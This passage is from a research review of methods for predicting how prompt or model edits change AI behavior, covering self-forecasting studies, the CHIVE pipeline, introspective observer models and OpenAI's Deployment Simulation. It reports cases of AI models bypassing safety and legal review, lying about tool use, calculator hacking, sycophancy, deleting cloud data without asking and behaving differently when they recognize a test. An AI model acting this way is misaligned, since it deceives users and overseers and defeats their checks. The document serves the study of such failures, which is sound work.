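In the dilemmas, GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to the choices it made after reasoning than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues interpret this as access to its long-term behavior, but the prediction question may have made the model consider the dilemma more carefully. Their analysis of Qwen3-32B fits the second explanation, because the prediction question spread that model's attention more widely over the text. They could separate the two explanations by also asking what a careful AI system in general would choose after reasoning.

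### Finding the point where an answer changes

Predicting whether a change will alter a model's answer requires knowing how large a change is needed. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to revise a case so that their own answer would change. For example, a model that judged a person's income to be below $50,000 had to change the person's age or education so that it would judge the income to be $50,000 or more. The datasets were small enough for the researchers to run each model on every possible case, so they knew exactly where its answers changed.

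Without further instructions, models nearly always found a revision that worked, but the revisions were far too large. To raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, in 46% of cases OpenAI's o3 chose the largest possible house, with the maximum number of floors, bathrooms and bedrooms. Almost anyone could predict that this would work, so we learn little about o3 from it.

When asked for the smallest change that would flip the answer, models usually changed too little. On the income cases, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. Across all datasets, models found the smallest sufficient change only 15% of the time. On the income cases, 91% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed revisions also failed under all 50 rewordings of the task, so random variation doesn't explain the failures.

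This is compatible with the favorable result on explanations, because a model can correctly report that education affects its answer and still be wrong about the size of that effect. A developer choosing between "be brief" and a 25-word limit needs to know how much each instruction would change the output.

### From these tasks to the effect of a prompt edit

| Study | What the model had to do | What this tests |
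|---|---|---|
| Blandfort and Pawar, eight evaluations | Forecast how often it shows a behavior in each condition | A rate |
| Blandfort and Pawar, demographic bias | Forecast the gap in approval rates between applicants | The effect of an input change on a rate |
| Binder and colleagues, main experiment | Predict a property of a short response | One answer |
| Binder and colleagues, "Are you sure?" | Predict whether a follow-up changes its answer | The effect of added context on one answer |
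| Mayne and colleagues, 2026 | Explain an answer so that others can predict a related one | One answer after an input change |
| Naphade and colleagues | Predict a word or a choice in a dilemma | One answer, or its probability |
| Mayne and colleagues, 2025 | Find the smallest revision that flips its answer | The effect of an input change on one answer |

None of these tasks involved predicting how a system prompt edit changes the rate of a behavior. The closest is the demographic bias task, where models forecast how approval rates differ between a 40-year-old white man and other applicants in otherwise identical cases. This is a Δ, but the input changes rather than the configuration. When models had only a description to work from, the correlation between forecast and actual differences was −0.11, so the forecasts were no help in ranking the differences.

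A model can correctly forecast the effect of changing a prompt even if its forecasts of the underlying rates are biased. If the true rate rises from 10% to 25% and the model predicts 2% and 17%, it gets the 15-point increase exactly right. But models often answered 0% for both prompts, which is the same as forecasting no change.

Changing a model's configuration can also change how it forecasts its own behavior. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to answer a question about its history of using forbidden tools when reasoning was off, but answered it when reasoning was on. A difference between forecasts made under the old and new prompts may therefore reflect a change in how the model describes itself rather than in how it behaves.

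Showing the model the exact test items gives better forecasts but saves little work. Forecasting each item takes one call to the model, and running the edited configuration on a short exchange takes only one or two. Forecasting would save much more work on long agent tasks, where the models were given only the opening.

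## Training predictors on the measured effects of prompt edits

Models forecast their own behavior poorly without training for the task, but a predictor can learn from the measured effects of thousands of prompt edits. In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues published a pipeline for this called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). They used its data to train models to predict the effects of edits and to test tools that read activations.

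An explanation's counterfactual simulatability is how well it helps someone predict what the model would do on a changed input. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) describes a test of this. A person sees an input, the model's output and its explanation, then either infers the output for another input or decides that the explanation doesn't support an inference. A good explanation covers many other inputs, and the inferences people draw from it are correct.

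### How CHIVE measures the effect of an edit

CHIVE takes most of its prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, looks for unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of them, and writes a yes-or-no question that defines it. An Opus agent then tests possible causes by editing the prompt and sampling new answers to each edited version. It makes about 10 to 15 edits per behavior for test data, with 30 answers each, and 5 to 8 for training data, with 10 answers each.

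Claude Sonnet 4.6 evaluates every answer with the same question, so the rates before and after an edit are comparable. Finally, Opus scores how well the experiments support the proposed cause, and the pipeline drops weakly supported investigations. One investigation costs about $1 to $2.

In one of these investigations, a user's animation script contained a function called randomNum(max, min). It multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, wrongly treated max as the upper limit in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters to a and b, the model made this error in 1 of 30.

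The agent's other edits to this prompt show how hard such effects are to guess. Adding a comment that explained what the parameters do lowered the error rate only from 87% to 73%. The rate was about 17% when only min kept its name and 7% when only max did, which are increases of about 14 and 4 points over the 3% rate with neutral names. Adding both increases to that 3% predicts a rate of 21% for the original code, so the interaction between the names accounts for the other 66 points.

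In one investigation, a model helped an employee covertly bypass safety review and legal oversight because its system prompt told it to be "direct, honest, and bold". In another, a model invented a file name for a tool call because its system prompt told it to respond with "NO other text". Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing. Karvonen and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so we can't tell how common such cases are. I doubt that many reviewers would have objected to either instruction.

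The researchers make test questions by turning each investigation into up to four claims. Each claim states that a particular edit would change the rate of a particular behavior by at least 30 percentage points, in either direction. The predictor receives the conversation, the behavior, its original rate and a description of the edit, and predicts whether the claim is true. The false claims come from edits that the agent chose to test, so they tend to sound plausible.

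### Tools that read activations gave no uplift

Karvonen and colleagues first tested whether three tools for examining the target model's activations help an outside predictor do better. An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activation at a given token. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into features, each with a short label. The predictor could call one of these tools up to five times per claim. The table gives AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

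| Available to the predictor | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Changing the number of tool calls made no real difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 optimize each tool's prompts and settings overnight.

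The tools' output usually mentioned both the thing the edit would change and the behavior, but almost never the connection between them. Among 479 true claims, a judge found only three for which the natural-language autoencoder's output stated that one caused the other. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these hints to the conversation-only forecast raised AUROC by only 0.001, so the predictor could already get nearly all of this information from the conversation.

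The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes misled the predictor. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma called a tool with the channel "xqc", which it had copied from a different tool's default value. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor predicted that changing the other tool's default wouldn't matter. The change eliminated the behavior. Without the autoencoder, the predictor had narrowly got this right. The example also shows that editing one tool's definition can change how a model uses another.

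These tools had helped earlier auditors find behaviors that researchers planted by fine-tuning. A planted behavior often shows up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. But the cause of a natural behavior is usually already in the prompt, so finding it in the activations gives the predictor little new information. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether the causal link is missing from activations or current tools fail to extract it. They didn't test persona vectors, and they excluded methods that alter activations because those come close to running the edit.

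### Models trained on the claims

Karvonen and colleagues then trained two models to judge claims about their own behavior, Qwen3-8B on 36,824 claims and Qwen3.5-397B on 40,368. Opus had investigated the smaller model, at a cost of about $26,000, so some of that model's improvement might come from learning what Opus knows. The larger model investigated itself, which rules out that explanation for its improvement.

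Both models improved substantially on claims from investigations they hadn't trained on. They also improved on claims from another source, PETRI, a tool that puts models through simulated scenarios relevant to alignment. On every set, they came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which had read the same conversations without special training. A developer who can use a model as strong as Opus would therefore gain little by training a predictor on this data. Training makes more sense for a developer who needs a small, cheap predictor to run many times.

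A good ranking doesn't guarantee usable yes-or-no answers. In another test, users asked whether the author of a story had behaved badly and added their own opinion. The models had to predict whether their own verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted a change. Afterwards, it correctly flagged 82% of the verdicts that would change and wrongly flagged 9% of the others. The trained Qwen3.5-397B wrongly flagged none but correctly flagged only 11%. Its AUROC was much better than those answers suggest, so a developer would have to use its probabilities and choose a threshold by testing.

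Training the models to explain their behavior in their own words worked less well. Karvonen and colleagues gave the explanations to other models, which judged the claims. The explanations helped weak models but hurt strong ones, because their confident descriptions of an edit's effects were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues had found that explanations helped, but in short yes-or-no cases. CHIVE selects for strange behavior in open-ended conversations, where a plausible account of the cause is more likely to be wrong.

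### What the claims leave out

In CHIVE, a claim that an edit changed a behavior counts as true only if the edit moved the behavior's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false only if it moved the rate by at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues left out claims about edits with effects in between, which makes the labels reliable but removes the hardest cases. An edit that raised a harmful behavior from 1% to 10% would alarm a safety team, but CHIVE would label the claim that it changed the behavior as false.

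The 30% minimum at the screening step matters even more, because it limits CHIVE to testing what changes the rate of behaviors that are already common. Developers also worry about edits that introduce a behavior nobody had seen, as happened when Grok began praising Hitler. CHIVE's claims include no such edits, so a predictor's accuracy on those claims is weak evidence that it could have warned xAI.

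The researchers also filtered out claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and effects that disappeared when a second agent made the same edit in slightly different words. For Gemma, these filters and a step that balanced true and false claims cut 4,433 claims to 1,294. The main results held without the filters. The tools still gave no uplift, although the predictors scored a few points lower. The trained models slightly beat Opus, by 0.015 and 0.033, mostly on behaviors with vague causes. But real edits have unstable effects and change several things at once, so a developer should expect performance closer to the unfiltered figures, or worse.

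Finally, each claim concerns one conversation, but the effect of a system prompt edit, Δ, is an average over all the conversations in which the prompt appears. A developer could ask a predictor about each of 400 conversations and average the answers, but this would cancel only errors that differ between conversations. If the predictor is wrong about what a new instruction will do, it will probably make the same mistake in most of the conversations.

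### When it is easier to run the edit

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could run the edited prompt and observe the result. They present their test as a stand-in for questions that no experiment can settle, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognized, without saying so, that it was being evaluated. If a tool gives wrong answers that researchers can check, they have less reason to trust it on questions like these.

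A predictor could still save work for a developer with too many candidate edits to run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 edits are harmful, and that a predictor catches 80% of harmful edits and raises false alarms on 20% of harmless ones. It flags 16 harmful edits and 196 harmless ones, 212 in total, and misses 4. If π is the share of edits that are harmful, h the share of harmful edits it catches and f its false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

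πh / [πh + (1 − π)f] = 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.196) ≈ 7.5%.

If half the edits in a test set were harmful, about 80% of the same predictor's flags would be correct. CHIVE balances true and false claims in the same way, so its accuracy figures are a poor guide to how many flags would be correct in practice. Opus 4.8, reading only the conversation, correctly judged 73% of the true claims and 74% of the false ones. At those rates it would flag about 269 of the 1,000 edits, of which about 15 would be harmful. Ordinary edits might be easier to dismiss than CHIVE's false claims, which would reduce the false alarms, but harmful edits with small effects would be harder to catch.

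The 212 flags would still be useful for deciding what to test first. Testing only those edits would find 16 of the 20 harmful ones with about a fifth of the runs needed to test everything, while 212 edits chosen at random would include about 4. But the predictor would miss the other 4 harmful edits, and the developer would release them untested. Catching 19 of the 20 would require a lower threshold for flagging. If the predictor's scores for harmful and harmless edits follow normal curves of equal width, a predictor with Opus's AUROC of 0.814 would have to flag about 650 of the 1,000 edits, saving only about a third of the runs.

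### An observer that shares the assistant's weights

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* describes a predictor built into the model it predicts. Chat models process a conversation as a series of turns, each marked with a role such as user or assistant. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to handle two more roles, one for questions about the assistant and one for an observer that answers them. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant but refers to it in the third person. The observer's answers stay out of the assistant's context, so they can't affect its later replies.

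In the first stage of training, the observer learned from about 50,000 examples. In half of them, it predicted what the assistant would do next. In the other half, it answered a question about a response written under an instruction it couldn't see, such as to adopt a persona. The second stage included 4,520 questions about edits, produced with CHIVE's method. For each question, the observer received the original conversation, a behavior, its original rate and a description of the edit, and had to predict the new rate.

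The reward for a forecast p was

1 − (p − y)²,

where y is the measured rate after the edit. This is the Brier score turned into a reward, and it is highest on average when the observer states the rate it actually expects. The researchers measured each rate on ten responses and moved it slightly away from 0 and 1, using y = (k + ½)/11 when k responses showed the behavior. In one example, removing a paragraph from a user's message lowered a behavior from 3 responses in 10 to 2, so y = 0.227. A forecast of 20% earns 0.999 and a forecast of 80% earns 0.672. Forecasting no change, at 30%, earns 0.995.

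The researchers set aside 200 questions about edits but report no score on them. We don't know whether the observer does better than always predicting no change, even though it trained on thousands of edits.

The study's main result is that the observer averaged an AUROC of 0.907 on five tests of recognizing misbehavior such as lying, cheating on code tests and sycophancy. GLM-5.3, a larger outside model that only read the transcripts, scored 0.828. The training on edits probably contributed little to the observer's score, because the first stage alone, which had no questions about edits, reached either 0.904 or 0.907 (the paper gives both). The second stage improved the observer's answers after written reasoning from 0.719 to 0.823, but these remained worse than its immediate answers.

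Two of the five tests involve predicting the effect of an edit, though the assistant has already given a response. In the sycophancy test, the question is whether the assistant's verdict on a story would have been different if the user hadn't offered an opinion. The observer scored 0.863, and GLM-5.3 scored 0.697 on a set of 400 such questions. However, an assistant trained to be honest and told at test time to disclose its motives scored 0.868, so other kinds of training can work as well on this test.

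The other test uses estimation questions, such as how many spots all the world's giraffes have. The observer predicts whether the assistant's estimates would rise, fall or stay the same if the user mentioned a bet in which a high number meant a donation to a bad cause. It scored 0.890 across this task and the reverse, in which the bet is removed. All 262 items came from nine estimation questions, and the edits all followed the same pattern. These results are encouraging, but predicting the effect of one familiar kind of edit is much easier than doing so for any edit a developer might make.

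Training also changed the assistant's own responses. The researchers tried to prevent this, but when the trained model wrote new answers to the prompts used in its prediction training, the median length fell from 178 words to 140. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping the original model in the product and using the trained copy only as a predictor. The scores above come from this arrangement, since the observer judged the original assistant's responses.

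Reading activations worked better here than in the CHIVE tests. When the task was to predict features of a response before the assistant wrote it, an activation oracle answered 71% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 63% for the observer and 48% for GLM-5.3. The oracle had an advantage because it had been trained to predict responses. The task also differs from CHIVE's, where an oracle has activations for the original prompt but not for the edited one. Those activations may indicate what the model is about to say, but the oracle still has to predict what the edit would change.

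### Predicting the effect of a single cue

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to predict the effect of a narrower edit, removing a hint from the prompt. They added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and asked the model whether its answer would change without the hint, and what the new answer would be. Qwen3-8B got both parts right 8.9% of the time before training and 83.4% afterwards.

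*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a developer's problem, because the cue was a system prompt in two of its three tasks. In one, the system prompt presented a story as the user's own or as someone else's, and the model had to predict whether its moral verdict would change without that prompt. In the other, the system prompt gave the user a role, such as fiction writer or kindergarten teacher, and the model had to predict whether it would refuse the user's request without that prompt.

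Training a model on its past behavior can leave it predicting how it used to behave. To address this, they trained Qwen3-8B on labels from its original behavior and added a penalty for drifting away from that behavior. The model still drifted a little, but where its old and new behavior implied different answers, its predictions matched the new behavior 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral verdicts and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, its predictions fitted the old behavior better. Karvonen and colleagues tried a similar penalty with CHIVE's data and found no improvement in accuracy, so the penalty may matter less for varied edits.

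This training works only if the cue changes the model's behavior reasonably often. Guo and colleagues note that a model that refuses nearly every harmful request, whatever the user's role, would just learn to answer "no change". Most edits to a mature product probably have little effect on most behaviors, so training on them could produce the same useless predictor.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a model during training when the reasoning it wrote before answering allowed another model to predict its answer to a changed question. For planted cues, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favors one option, a score combining cues caught and false alarms avoided rose by about 35 points. For a broader range of changes, such as asking the same question about a different substance, prediction accuracy rose by about 2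 points. Training on one kind of change didn't improve results on the other.

The method also worked less well for cues against an answer, where the combined score rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues in favor of an answer. This could be a serious weakness for system prompts, since many of their rules are prohibitions.

CHIVE's training data are much more varied, and models trained on them improved on planted cues they had not been trained on. This suggests that varied edits are better for training, but Karvonen and colleagues used different models and scores, so the results aren't directly comparable.

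### Why the findings on privileged access differ

Several of these studies also tested for privileged access by training a second model on the same records of the first model's behavior.

| Study | What the models predicted | Model itself | Other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Whether "Are you sure?" changes Llama's answer | 74.5% correct | 76.5% correct |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen's answer without a hint | 83.4% correct | 58.1% correct |
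| Karvonen and colleagues | Effects of varied edits | No advantage | Equally good |
| *Introspective Oversight* | Five tests, two about edits | 0.907 AUROC | 0.684 and 0.647 AUROC |

The sharpest conflict is between the results of Li and colleagues and those of Karvonen and colleagues, because both compared Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. Karvonen and colleagues trained each model on 23,944 claims about itself and the same number about the other, and neither had an advantage on claims about itself. They suggest that privileged access may be fragile, and that a model has to learn how the target generally behaves before it can use any private information. Learning this is quick when every edit removes a hint, but 23,944 examples may be too few when the edits are varied.

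The form of the question could also explain the difference. To predict its answer without a hint, Qwen can work out what it would choose on the original question. Llama has to guess which option Qwen prefers, including on questions that Qwen gets wrong. Binder and colleagues gave models a similar task, predicting their own short answers, and the models did have an advantage. To judge a CHIVE claim, a model has to estimate how often a behavior would appear across many long responses to a different prompt. It can't do that by answering a single question, so it may have to rely on general knowledge of how models behave, which another model can learn equally well.

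The large gap in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* is harder to interpret. The two other models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, are larger than the observer and were trained on the same data. On the two tests about edits, none of their runs listed in the appendices scored above 0.71. But GLM-5.3, without training, averaged 0.828 across the five tests just by reading the transcripts. Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super did much worse with the same transcripts, so they must have failed to use information in them. Some of the observer's advantage may come from shared weights, but some comes from how badly the other two models learned the task.

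Mayne and colleagues provide a little more support for privileged access. Their models had a small advantage, and even the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, had one. This suggests that the advantage didn't come only from hidden reasoning that the substitute explainers couldn't read.

A null result is also hard to treat as final. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines privileged access as something a model can show "under appropriate elicitation", so someone who believes models have it can always reply that the researchers asked in the wrong way. Developers can avoid this question by training their own model and a capable outside model on the same edits, then testing both on unseen edits against a forecast of no change. If the outside model does as well, it is the better choice, because developers can keep using it when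 they change the product's model.

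## Replaying real conversations before release: OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

A developer who tests an edit instead of predicting its effect still has to choose the test inputs. Hand-written test sets leave out whatever their writers didn't think of, such as the hostile threads that set off Grok. In June 2026, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which takes its inputs from users' past conversations with the product. They tested it only on model changes, so how well it would forecast the effect of a new system prompt or tool is an open question, though several of their results are relevant.

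### The five steps

Let Y be the model people are using now and X the candidate to replace it.

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with Y and keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message. This text is a conversation prefix, h, and D_Y is the distribution it comes from.
2. X writes the next response to each prefix, in surroundings as close as possible to the real product. The notation X → Y stands for these simulated responses. The arrow runs from the model that writes to the model whose conversations supplied the prefixes.
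3. An automated audit searches the responses for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. For each category of misbehavior c, the developer fixes a grading procedure and computes r_c(X → Y), the share of simulated responses that show it. This is the forecast of r_c(X), the rate after X's release.
5. After release, the developer applies the same procedure to real conversations with X and compares the two rates.

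To forecast GPT-5.4's behavior from conversations with GPT-5.2, for instance, OpenAI computed r_c(5.4 → 5.2). Each replay stops after one response, so it can't show how the user would have reacted. Simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four reasoning models of the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. The sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes conversations with attached files, enterprise customers' conversations, and API traffic, where outside developers write their own system prompts. The results therefore describe only ChatGPT as OpenAI configures it.

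Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded each final response for 20 categories of behavior. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool.

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues first tested whether the replay correctly predicted which behaviors would become more or less common. They compared it with Challenging Prompts, a set of difficult conversations that earlier models had answered poorly. OpenAI reports scores on this set in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts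 in 7.

Three of the baseline's six misses concerned extremism, where Challenging Prompts found no failures in any of the models and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the replay was right in 9 of 10 and the baseline in 7. The misses still count, because a test that never finds a failure can't be used to predict a change. Thirteen cases is a small sample. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, the replay was right 20 times and the baseline 16.

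The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 12 of 13 result as 92% accuracy but omitted that it covers only disallowed content. Across all tracked categories, accuracy on large changes was 84%.

The forecast rates also correlated strongly with the realized ones, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale over 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases). Much of this correlation arises because behaviors that are common in one model tend to stay common in the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation with the outcome of about 0.88 for the forecast and about 0.87 for the previous model's rate, and both have a median multiplicative error of about 1.5.

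GPT-5.4 was the only release for which the team registered its forecasts before seeing the outcomes. The team registered the first forecasts on March 6, before the release, then improved the simulation and replaced them on April 20. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but no one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

These forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change (p = 0.66). The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in responses per 100,000.

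| Behavior | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Realized rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the replay predicted this almost exactly. But for fabricated facts, the forecast was less than half the actual rate, and using the old rate as the forecast would have come close.

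A few common behaviors determine the overall result, because the registered test scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed count. Replay would have beaten the no-change forecast if the test had excluded fabricated facts, and would have trailed it by about two and a half times as much if the test had excluded lying about tools. The test therefore gives no reason to prefer replay, on average, to last month's numbers, but it doesn't show that replay is useless for estimating rates.

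The replay predicted rates, rather than directions, better than the Challenging Prompts baseline in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers found and corrected an error in that baseline after seeing the outcomes, and they say the result shouldn't count as confirmation.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The behavior appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later audited a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found it, so the method would have exposed the problem before release. This is encouraging, but it is a single success with a fairly common behavior.

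For GPT-5.4, the replay underestimated the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21. The forecast was well below GPT-5.2's rate, so it predicted a fall, but the rate then tripled. Chance can't explain this error, because in the sample of about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, the forecast rate corresponds to three or four cases and the realized rate to about 70.

To find the causes of such errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This splits the error into two factors:

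r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first factor on the right measures the effect of using old conversations instead of new ones, and the second measures how far the simulation differs from the real product. With a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so flaws in the simulation must account for a factor of at least 8 in the error on calculator hacking.

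The numerator and denominator of the second factor use the same model and the same source of conversations. Only the software and tools around the model differ, and this alone changed the rate of a behavior at least eightfold, which matters a great deal for forecasting configuration changes. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a sampling pipeline different from the one used in production. They have since corrected the pipeline, but they don't identify which difference suppressed the behavior.

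They are optimistic because engineering can improve a simulation, whereas nobody can sample future conversations. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) explained that the forecasts for GPT-5.5 could not be validated fairly because the pipeline had changed too much since OpenAI made them. The same report found no calculator hacking in a simulated release of GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation has probably improved, but the earlier error makes this result weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Replays of GPT-5.5's own traffic had a median error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior.

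### Whether a model can tell a replay from real use

A model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested. OpenAI reports that this evaluation awareness has already influenced alignment test results. Replays should cause less of it because the text comes from a real conversation.

To measure this, Williams and colleagues gave whole conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was ordinary traffic or an evaluation. It classified 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replays as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% for each group of traditional tests. Those tests included ordinary coding and mathematics benchmarks as well as tests for scheming.

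The researchers also looked for signs of test awareness in the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote before answering. Explicit reasoning that it was undergoing an alignment test appeared in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replays and 26.8% of the scheming tests. Metagaming, a broader category that covers any reasoning about oversight, appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of replays and up to 76% of traditional tests.

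The nearly equal rates are strong evidence that replays avoid the obvious signs of a test. The classifier relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py, and a replay keeps the format of the real conversation. But the rates don't show that replays are indistinguishable from real use, because the classifier had to separate tests from ordinary traffic, and an unrealistic tool result might not look like a test. The forecasts could therefore have large errors even when evaluation awareness is low.

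The results are also less favorable for newer models doing agentic work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so Astra may also think about tests more often in real use. When OpenAI excluded the tasks on which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, close to the 53% in the full set. This check would miss awareness that a model doesn't write down.

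### Simulating tools for coding agents

Replaying a coding agent's session is much harder than replaying a chat. The agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and online services, and these systems have changed since the original session. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI therefore had another language model invent the tool results. Williams and colleagues gave their simulator four kinds of help:

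- the original session, so that an identical tool call gets an identical result;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands;
- a database of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

The simulator can also use the original session to reproduce failures, such as a service that was briefly down. This matters because unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave. The original session helps less when the new model takes very different actions from the old one.

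The researchers tested the simulator on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge based on GPT-5.4 was given the real ending of a session and a simulated one, and had to pick the real one. Without the extra help, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

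The judge may have been too easy to fool because the researchers spent eight rounds tuning the simulator's instructions against it, although they also strengthened the judge. In later tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the judge chose the simulated session over the real one about 42% of the time.

The measured rates of misbehavior are better evidence. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, the rates were just about within the error bars of the real ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the replay predicted more serious overreach, such as deleting cloud data without asking, than GPT-5.5 had shown. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's internal use.

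### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders cannot access ChatGPT's traffic, and a new product has none. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of users' chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. WildChat also supplied most of the prompts for CHIVE.

The average multiplicative error rose from 1.75 with recent private data to 2.44 with WildChat. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Graders normally read the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see. Withholding it raised the average error for misaligned behavior from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

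In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat rates and production rates. Calculator hacking appeared in GPT-5.1's replays at about its production rate, even though no WildChat user had encountered that behavior. But errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most connected with agents, such as lying about tools, than for the other categories.

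WildChat has few long conversations. In the sample, about 67% had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. A developer could use WildChat to check how a new instruction about tone affects short exchanges, but would learn very little from it about the effects of editing tool instructions, which make up most of the text in real system prompts.

### Replaying a configuration change

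To adapt the method, a developer would keep the model fixed and vary the configuration. Both the old configuration C and the new one C′ would generate a response to each of the same n prefixes, and one grader would mark all the responses without knowing which configuration produced them. If the behavior appears only under C′ for b prefixes and only under C for a prefixes, the estimated effect is

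Δ = (b − a) / n,

with a standard error of about √(a + b) / n when the behavior is rare. Suppose that, in 100,000 prefixes, a behavior appears only under the new configuration 40 times, only under the old one 15 times, and under both 10 times. Its rate has risen from 25 to 50 per 100,000, and the 95% interval for the increase runs from about 10 to 40.

The old configuration has to be replayed too, even though the logs already contain its responses, because rates in replays can differ from rates in production. GPT-5.2's harassment rate, for example, was 56.0 per 100,000 in production but 37.6 in OpenAI's replays. GPT-5.4's rate in replays was 36.5. Comparing that with GPT-5.2's production rate would predict a fall of about a third, while comparing it with GPT-5.2's replay rate predicts almost no change. GPT-5.4's production rate turned out to be 63.4, so the second prediction was much closer.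 OpenAI now compares replays with replays. When it forecast GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior in ChatGPT, it used GPT-5.5's conversations as prefixes for both models.

A developer who needs a rate and not only a difference could scale the old production rate by the simulated change:

r(C′) ≈ r_production(C) × r_simulated(C′) / r_simulated(C).

For harassment, this gives 54.4, an error of 1.17 instead of the original forecast's 1.74. But across the nine kinds of disallowed content with published figures for GPT-5.4, it improves four forecasts, worsens four and leaves one about the same, because dividing by a noisy rate adds noise.

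Testing many categories also produces false alarms. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI flagged any change that would occur by chance less than 10% of the time and did not correct for the number of comparisons. With 20 categories and no real changes, this rule could flag about two. A developer could estimate how many false alarms to expect by running a null test on the same prefixes.

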